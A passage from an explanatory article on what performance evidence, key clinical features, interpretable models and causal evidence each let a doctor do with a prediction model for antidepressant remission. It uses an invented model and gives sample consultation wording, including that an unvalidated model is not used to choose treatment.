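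In the invented model, the advice to find a job has the same kind of support, even though it sounds more sensible. If a trial showed that helping people into work improves their depression, the doctor could give that advice without a prediction model.

A low prediction can still be useful. A patient who learns that only 3 in 10 people like her recover fully on drug A may decide to start psychotherapy at the same time or arrange an early follow-up appointment. The prediction indicates that she may need more help, but choosing which kind requires evidence about those treatments.

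### What each kind of knowledge supports

The table shows what a doctor can do with each kind of knowledge if it is the only kind she has. "Causal evidence" means evidence, preferably from a randomised trial, about what happens when someone changes a treatment or a circumstance.

| Task | Performance evidence | Key clinical features | Interpretable model | Causal evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
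| State the number and its uncertainty | Essential: shows how often such predictions came true | Don't show whether the number is right | Lets her recalculate the number but not confirm it | Not needed |
| Say what it rests on | Describes the patients behind the number | Give the main reasons, their direction and rough size | Gives each feature's exact contribution | Needed only to call a feature a cause |
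| Judge whether it fits this patient | Shows whether researchers tested it in similar people | Show which entries to check and what is missing | Also shows the exact effect of a corrected entry | Helps if the patient will receive unusual care |
| Explain a disagreement | Shows who is usually right, if anyone has measured it | Show whether the model already uses the doctor's reason | Shows how much weight the model gives that reason | Rarely settles it |
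| Compare treatments | Shows how accurate the predictions are for each drug | Show which features change the gap between drugs | Shows exactly where the predicted gap comes from | Essential: shows whether the drug makes the difference |
| Advise what to change | No support | Suggest questions for research | Shows only how the prediction would change | Essential |

An interpretable model gives the doctor more detail than the key features do, but no task in the table is possible only with an interpretable model. Its advantage is greatest when she needs an exact figure after correcting an entry, though a program that lets her change the inputs can also provide that figure. To compare treatments, she also needs to know the patient's preferences, which are not in any of the table's columns.

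### Wording for the invented model

A doctor can't go through the whole table in an appointment. PETRUSHKA takes only three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, so any explanation has to be short. For the wording below, suppose that the hospital's test of the invented model took place and that the researchers measured remission after twelve weeks. With performance evidence alone, the doctor could say:

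> "I've used a computer program to estimate how likely drug A is to clear your depression. Of 100 people with an estimate like yours, about 30 had almost no symptoms left after twelve weeks. The other 70 still had symptoms, though some of them may have felt better. I can't tell which group you would be in."

If she also knows the key clinical features, she can give reasons, name the kind of patient she is comparing her with, and check the entries:

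> "Your estimate is lower than it would be for someone with milder symptoms who has a job and is trying a first antidepressant. The program has counted your last antidepressant as one that didn't work. How long did you take it, and why did you stop?"

If the patient stopped after ten days because of nausea, the doctor can correct the entry and tell her that the estimate is now about 45 in 100. If the entry was right, she can go on to drug B, which has a predicted chance of 25%. Suppose that trials have compared the drugs and found a similar small difference, and that drug A more often causes sexual problems:

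> "The program predicts a slightly lower chance of recovery with drug B, about 25 in 100. It predicts slightly better chances with drug A for everyone, so this isn't a sign that A suits you in particular. Drug A is more likely to cause sexual problems. How much would that bother you, compared with a slightly better chance of recovering?"

The patient may notice that employment is one of the inputs and ask whether she should look for work:

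> "People with jobs did better on this drug, but they may have differed from you in other ways. I can't promise that getting a job would help the drug to work. If you'd like help getting back to work, we can talk about that separately."

If the doctor thinks the estimate is wrong, she can say so and give her reason:

> "I think your real chance may be lower than this, because the program doesn't use information about alcohol. I don't know exactly how much lower. I'd like to talk about your drinking before we decide."

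All of this assumes a test that never took place. For the invented model as it stands, the doctor should say something else:

> "There is a program that gives an estimate for this drug, and I can show you exactly how the program works. But nobody has checked whether its estimates come true, so I won't use it to choose your treatment."
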